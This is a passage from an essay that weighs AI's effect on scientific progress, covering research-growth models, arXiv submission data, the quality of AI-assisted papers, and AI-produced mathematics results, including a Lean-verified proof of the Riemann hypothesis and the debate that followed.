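MacAskill and Moorhouse are optimistic because of how fast they expect research effort to grow. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort matches human research effort and then grows fivefold a year for a decade, or about ten-millionfold in total. Their model then gives more than 300 years of progress in ten. Rescher's formula gives a similar answer. If annual output grew fivefold every year for ten years, total output to date would grow about 610,000-fold, as much as in about 270 years of ordinary growth. This would mean about 50 trillion papers, so the comparison makes sense only if research is measured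 by workdays or spending, as Rescher allowed. He predicted a slowdown because he expected research spending to level off. If AI kept multiplying research effort, that premise would no longer hold, but this wouldn't refute his law.

The numbers in such models are open to dispute. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) notes that some economists reject the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, because they think either that the measurements are flawed or that ideas are getting cheaper to produce. It lists at least five measures of research productivity, which do not move together.

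Effort could grow this fast if AI systems improved AI itself. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use a quantity r to describe whether this process would speed up or die out. r is roughly the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time accumulated research on it doubles. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same computers.

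Suppose AI systems do all the research, and accumulated research doubles in a year. The next doubling requires twice as much work, but the workforce is now 2^r times as large, so the doubling takes 2/2^r years.

| r | Time for the next doubling | What happens to progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | Slows down |
| 1 | 12 months | Continues at the same pace |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | Speeds up |
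| 1.9 | 6.4 months | Speeds up quickly |

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in this range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They stress that the data are limited. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such an acceleration is about as likely as not.

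Here too, multiplying research by a given factor always brings the same number of doublings. These logarithmic returns do not rule out an explosion, because each doubling enlarges the workforce. Most first-rate results don't enlarge the workforce. The discovery of a new particle, for example, doesn't produce more physicists, so other sciences would speed up only as long as AI research kept supplying them with more researchers.

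In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind leave open how AI's ability will grow with computing power. They expect slow progress if each equal gain in ability needs exponentially more computing power, and exponential progress if ability grows in proportion to computing power. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. The scientific literature takes 47 years to grow that much. Progress could therefore be fast even with logarithmic returns, as long as computing power kept growing tenfold a year and was what research lacked.

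### Excellent systems and plentiful ones

If the Coles were right, the number of papers AI produces matters little. A few systems as good as the best scientists would be worth far more than a million that wrote competent minor papers, because the million would be no more useful than the physicists the Coles thought science could spare.

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar argument about computing power. Developers can use it to run more copies of a system or to build a smarter one, and a given number of smarter systems is often more capable than twice as many of the old ones. They point out that the best human researchers in some fields are hundreds of times as productive as their colleagues, although human brains differ only modestly in size.

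But AI also blurs the Coles' contrast between the elite and everyone else. A company can copy its best system as often as its computers allow, which no physics department could do with Gell-Mann. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. If the number of major discoveries depends on the size of the elite, it would then rise enormously.

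Identical copies of an AI might be worth less than the same number of different people. The Coles considered ordinary scientists dispensable because others could have done the same work, and this is true of identical copies by definition. If a thousand copies all pick the same problem as the most promising, 999 of them may be wasted, so developers would have to make them work on different problems.

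*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives another reason why sustained acceleration in AI research may require more AI researchers as well as better ones. In its model, more capable systems raise the ceiling on what research can achieve, but research approaches that ceiling only as efficiency gains supply more AI labour.

Ordinary AI work is worth more if the Ortega hypothesis is true. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. By one of their estimates, determining these structures by experiment would have taken millions of researcher-years. Hardly any of them is a major finding in itself, but biologists can look one up when they need it. The predictions do not replace all experiments, which can reveal details that matter for drug design.

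Having AI do the groundwork speeds up discovery only until another step becomes the limit. Suppose a major discovery takes 90 person-years of routine measurement and ten of interpreting the results. If AI did all the measuring, the same number of scientists could make discoveries ten times as fast. After that, even a millionfold increase in measurements would not help unless AI could also interpret them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes the same effect in AI research, where the tasks that improve most slowly come to make up most of the cost and eventually limit the rate of progress.

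AI may also produce groundwork on the wrong questions. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* warns that AI could draw scientists towards questions that suit computers and away from important ones with little data. Under the Ortega hypothesis, minor work helps only if someone eventually needs it, and a field with plenty of data may already have enough minor work.

### Instruments and experiments

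If Rescher is right about instruments, cheap reasoning probably would not remove the main obstacle. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task will fall by a factor of at least four each year. At a fourfold annual drop, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. The cost of a telescope or particle accelerator would not necessarily fall as well.

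In the earlier example of Rescher's levels, the fifth level of instruments costs $10 billion and the sixth $100 billion. If reasoning made up half the cost of each level and became free, the two levels would cost $5 billion and $50 billion, and each new level would still cost ten times as much as the last. Even if reasoning made up 90 percent of the cost, making it free would let scientists afford only one more level, with its five results.

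Rescher also argued that computers can never have all the information they need to solve problems. On his view of science, the missing information is often a measurement nobody has made yet, and better reasoning cannot replace it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could get much more out of existing data and equipment. If experiments were scarce and reasoning was abundant, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of research to designing the best experiments. Simulations could replace some experiments, and robots could eventually run others. This is a good objection to Rescher's assumption that scientists exhaust each level before moving up, since they may have missed many discoveries in the data they already have. But once AI had found those discoveries, researchers would again need new data, so this could be another temporary burst.

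Waiting is harder to avoid. Genewein and colleagues accept that even AI researchers working at superhuman speed would have to run ever larger experiments and wait for the results, although better hypotheses might reduce the number they need. If a ten-year drug project includes six years of trials, instant reasoning would shorten it to six years at best, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even AI that surpassed humans in general might not speed up technological progress very much, because of experiments, supply chains and regulation. AI research also involves waiting, since training a leading model can take three months or more.

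MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for such obstacles by requiring ten times as much growth in research effort, which their scenarios still easily exceed. In a footnote, they consider a more pessimistic model in which the rate of progress grows only as the logarithm of the number of researchers, because most of the additional researchers can do little but wait. A ten-millionfold increase in researchers would then make progress about 13 times as fast. They concede that this is too close to the tenfold target to make a clear case, especially if discoveries also get harder.

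In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor challenge the common assumption that science as a whole will speed up if AI helps at every stage, from summarising the literature to peer review. They object that scientific output has already grown enormously without a matching increase in progress.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that progress is an average over all fields, so mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few experiments could make up for slow ones. How well this works under Rescher's law depends on those fields' share of science. If they make up half of it and the rest does not speed up, they must advance at 19 times their usual pace for science as a whole to advance ten times as fast as usual, and their stock would have to grow about 10,000-fold in a decade. If they make up only a tenth, they must advance at 91 times their usual pace, and their stock would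 have to grow by a factor of about 2 × 10^19.

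## What AI-assisted research has produced so far

AI has so far produced more work and better work, but mostly separately. Scientists who use it as an assistant are posting far more papers, most of them ordinary. Mathematicians and AI companies have used it to solve famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. The 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 equaled less than 1 percent of the number of papers one preprint server received the month before. The rise in volume therefore explains almost none of the major results.

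### More papers

The rise is easiest to see at arXiv, a server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions grew by about 10 percent a year over the first eight years and by 40 percent a year over the last two. At the older rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026. The other 15,700 or so are a rough estimate of AI's contribution. Submissions to the server's AI category rose more than sixfold in two years (Avasthi, 2026), but partly because so many people now study AI.

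Since 1 October, each submitter may send in only two papers a month, a limit Boboris calls a stopgap while the server improves its moderation. Gault (2026) describes several earlier restrictions. The server had stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science, begun to require that an existing author endorse each new author, and threatened year-long bans for people who submitted careless AI-written work. SocArXiv, a similar server for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for three months from November 2025 to ease the pressure on its moderators, according to its director, Cohen (2026).

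Submissions kept rising despite the cap, and in October the server received 42,152, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). A limit of two a month affects only people who would otherwise submit three or more, and co-authors can take turns submitting. If many authors are each writing one more paper a year than before, the cap will make little difference.

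Many of the new papers add little. The server's staff complain about "thin papers of narrow scope" and about authors who slice one study into several articles. Like fake papers, slicing lowers the share of the literature that is first-rate.

The extra 15,700 papers a month are still a small addition to world output. They come to about 190,000 a year, which is 5 percent of the world's annual output of science and engineering articles and 0.2 percent of everything published since 1963. The three laws hardly differ over so short a time. If the extra papers were as good as the rest, there would be about 5 percent more first-rate results a year under each law, too small an increase to detect. The extra output is also far below what a century of progress in a decade would require under any of the three laws.

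### Paper quality and the range of topics

*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (*Science*, 2025) is the largest study of how language models affect scientific writing. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues examined about two million preprints posted on three servers between 2018 and mid-2024, and used a statistical detector to find abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write. Researchers who began using these models then posted about a third more papers on arXiv, and over 50% more on the servers for biology and the social sciences.

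Kusumegi and colleagues also found that good writing was no longer a sign of good work. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of later publication in a peer-reviewed journal among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among those written with it. A language model can give a weak study the style of a strong one, so editors and readers have lost a quick way to judge what deserves their time.

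The study's detector misses authors who thoroughly rewrite the AI's text, and it cannot distinguish someone who had a model polish their English from someone who had it write the paper. Authors may also have started using AI just when they had more to publish. Journal publication is a much lower standard than first-rate work, and the data end before AI systems could carry out much research themselves.

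Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied the use of AI in research across 41.3 million natural science papers in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature*. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations, or about 1.6 times as many per paper. But where scientists adopted AI, the range of topics under study shrank by 4.63 percent, and scientists engaged 22 percent less with one another's work.

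AI alone probably doesn't explain all of the individual gains, because ambitious and well-funded scientists are likely to adopt new tools first. Papers that use fashionable methods also get more citations. The sample goes back decades, so "AI" here mostly means machine learning for analysing data, and the effects of current systems could differ.

The loss of less than 5 percent in the range of topics matters more because the same scientists were also publishing more. More papers on a slightly narrower range of topics means more people working on the same problems, and therefore more duplicated discoveries. Kusumegi and colleagues found that AI search led readers to newer papers and more books than ordinary search did, which seems to suggest the opposite. But the two findings are compatible, since a scientist can read more widely and still choose a problem with plenty of data because AI works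 well on it.

Both studies suggest that AI raises the number of papers per scientist. Neither counts first-rate results.

### Hundreds of open problems

The best evidence on major results comes from mathematics, where a list of recognised open problems existed before AI could solve them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes what the company published on 6 October 2026 as a broad range of new results from an unreleased model. The table uses figures from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

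| | Number | Share of problems attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Open problems given to the model | about 4,000 | 100% |
| Problems with a result | 372 | 9.3% |
| Problems solved completely | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Results on an AI-made list of the 500 most important open problems | 90 | 2.3% |
| Results at the level of a Fields Medal | at least 3 | 0.08% |

*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole exercise cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result counting the failures. By comparison, American universities spent a little over $50,000 for each extra chemistry article.

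Three Fields-level results among 372 is a high share, but one batch cannot show which law holds. That would require judging a much larger batch by the same standard, drawn from a list that excludes the problems this model had already solved. OpenAI's success rate was 45 percent in an earlier announcement and 9 percent in October. The drop could mean that the easier problems were running out or that OpenAI had tried a harder list.

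A problem can stay open for fifty years because nobody cared about it, so the number of open problems that AI has solved is a poor guide to the importance of its work. For example, the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website lists more than a thousand problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and AI systems have been solving some of them since 2025. In notes to a public record of these solutions, the mathematician Terence Tao warns that the problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude. Some are very hard and very interesting, but hardly anyone had tried many others.

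Tao's description is close to the assumption from which Cotton-Barratt derived logarithmic returns. If that assumption holds, a given AI model will need ten times as much computing for each further batch of solutions. A better model would make new problems accessible, much as a more powerful instrument does in Rescher's account. Returns could diminish within each generation of models while overall progress stayed fast, as long as new generations kept coming.

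### The Riemann hypothesis and the Fourier transform

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how regularly prime numbers occur. The problem had been open for 167 years, and many mathematicians considered it the most important unsolved problem in their field.

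The proof Alpöge published consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written. Alpöge also tried to produce an English version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. He called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

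Volunteers confirmed the proof within about a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same proof. Two separate tools then confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib. Finally, several programs written in different programming languages checked the proof's steps. Two of these programs have been formally proved never to accept a false argument.

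This took far more human guidance than OpenAI's October results. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, according to a *Quanta* article summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. That gives some support to the Ortega hypothesis, since much of that number theory is modest work. But the proof may need only the major theorems. Someone could check this in the Lean code, which, unlike a reference list, must include or import every result it uses.

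OpenAI's other major results include work on the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and which phones and medical scanners compute constantly. The usual method takes about n log n steps for n measurements. In October OpenAI published algorithms that take very slightly fewer steps, both for the transform and for multiplying whole numbers, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) described in *The Mathocalypse*. Most experts had believed n log n was the best possible for multiplication.

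In November, according to Andreas Maier (2026), OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) operations are both sufficient and necessary to compute the transform in the standard linear-circuit model, which allows only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. For a million measurements, log n is about 20 (in base 2) and its square root is about 4.5, so the new figure is lower by a factor of about 4.5. Constant factors, which this kind of formula ignores, could cancel the gain in practice.

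### Whether these results are first-rate

If a first-rate result is one that solves a problem experts consider among the most important, AI has produced at least one, so its contribution is no longer limited to routine papers. Rescher's seismological test, which measures a result's importance by how much of the textbook would have to change without it, is harder to apply.

The Fourier result does well on this test because textbooks that describe n log n as probably optimal will need correcting. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a less clear case. Mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and many theorems assume it. The proof makes those theorems certain, which is a great gain, but their text will change little. A disproof would have forced far more rewriting. Rescher also required that a first-rate insight improve our picture of nature. Whether the proof improves our picture of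 numbers depends on its ideas, which mathematicians have yet to extract from the code.

A more serious obstacle to generalizing from these successes to research as a whole is that mathematicians had identified the problems as important long before any AI attempted them. Most research doesn't start from a list of important problems, and much of a scientist's skill lies in choosing a question whose answer will matter.

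Suppose that one in 10,000 possible questions has a first-rate answer, and that an AI system can answer 9.3 percent of questions, important or not. Given 4,000 questions that experts have picked out as important, it produces 372 first-rate results. Given 4,000 questions chosen at random, it produces an average of 0.04, or about one in every 27 such batches. Its success rate is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the experts' choice of questions.

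Real undirected research would do better than this, because neither scientists nor AI systems choose questions at random. But the example shows why the yield from a list of famous problems is no guide to the yield from papers in general. The list is also limited. OpenAI's model produced results on 90 of the top 500 problems in one release, and a few more such releases could cover most of those AI can solve. After that, somebody will have to pose new problems of the same importance. Some great discoveries were never on any list. Wilhelm Röntgen, for example, discovered X-rays in 1895 while studying something else.

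AI appears to have greatly improved the best attempts at known problems. It is still unknown how often AI will find something important that nobody had asked about. That frequency matters more for the three laws, because they concern everything a field publishes.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

In September 2026, two months before the Riemann proof, 25 Fields medalists published a declaration against the AI companies' race to solve famous problems. Tao, one of the signatories, posted it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

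The signatories argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, because nobody could solve it without them. Other mathematicians then spent years studying and simplifying these ideas through talks and discussions, until the ideas could fit into a textbook. An AI company can now announce the answer without isolating the ideas or crediting the earlier work behind them. The signatories fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

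More than 7,000 people had signed the letter within a week, but some prominent mathematicians declined. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that there is a crisis and that people learn from working on problems. For example, as a boy he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but discovered a rule about sequences of differences that helped him years later. He objects to making understanding the main goal for everyone. Some mathematicians want above all to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, while for others it is the reverse, and he thinks mathematics has been better for having both.

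In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, takes up thousands of pages, more than anyone can fully absorb, and mathematicians routinely use theorems they have never fully understood. In his view, a machine-checked proof gives them one more theorem to build on. In the other response, Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal. But he points out that universities and journals have rewarded the number of papers for decades, and he finds it strange to blame machines for being good at what those institutions reward.

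Nguyen is right that a theorem can be useful to people who don't understand its proof. Anyone who needed the Riemann hypothesis can now use it. But mathematicians mainly hoped a proof would give them new methods for other problems, and a correct proof that nobody can follow does not yet do that. The declaration is therefore more convincing about proofs like this one than as a forecast, since AI may learn to explain proofs as well as find them. Alpöge's 250,000 pages suggest that it could not yet explain a proof of this size.

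The dispute also affects any future count of first-rate results. Until recently, a historian could use solved problems as a rough measure of new ideas, because the two came together. If AI solves problems without producing new ideas, the count of solved problems will jump in 2026 even if the number of new ideas does not. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving "motivated explanations", which show why an argument works, the kind of academic credit that mathematicians now give for proving open problems.

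### Checking and choosing what to read

Finding a result, confirming it and recognising its importance used to take comparable effort. In mathematics, AI has greatly reduced the effort of finding results, and Lean does the same for confirming them. Volunteers confirmed 17 million lines of proof in about a day. According to Torres, Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years.

Most work is not in a form that a computer can check so thoroughly. Of the October results, 42 percent had a complete proof in Lean, so mathematicians must check more than 200 by other means. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three results and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. AI can also help with ordinary checking. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician's 940-page attempted proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared online, and readers using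 AI models reported problems in it within hours.

Preprint servers already have difficulty with much simpler checks. arXiv's September submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the server's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors take up much of the moderators' time with poor papers, which can delay good papers by days or weeks. Avasthi objects that the number of papers entering the scientific record now depends on how much time volunteers have rather than on how much science people are doing.

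A delay of a few weeks is a nuisance but loses no discoveries. Readers' attention is a more serious limit, as it was in crowded fields before AI. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a month, ten of them first-rate, and its specialists can read all 1,000 closely. They find all ten. AI then doubles output to 2,000, and the extra papers include two first-rate ones. If the specialists still read 1,000 papers and choose them at random, they will find about six of the 12. That is 40 percent fewer than before, even though the field produced 20 percent more first-rate work.

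Now suppose the specialists can pick out the worse half of the papers at a glance. They will find all 12, and the field is better off than before. The effect of the extra papers depends on how well readers can tell good papers from bad without reading them closely. The finding by Kusumegi and colleagues about polished prose is important because AI has weakened one of the signs readers relied on, just when they needed it more. As in drug research, a somewhat better test could be more useful than having many times as many candidates.

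AI may eventually supply that test. An AI system ranked the 500 most important open problems that Leech and colleagues used to assess OpenAI's results, but ranking well-known problems is easier than spotting an important idea in a paper that nobody has cited. Unless AI learns to spot such ideas, recognised first-rate results may keep arriving at a roughly constant pace, limited by the number of expert readers, however many papers AI helps to write. The historical record would then look as Rescher predicted, even if discoveries had not become harder to make.

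Outside mathematics, checking usually takes longer because it needs experiments. Scientists who use AI already have a backlog of untested hypotheses. Generating ten times as many hypotheses would mainly lengthen that backlog, unless AI also helped them choose which to test first.
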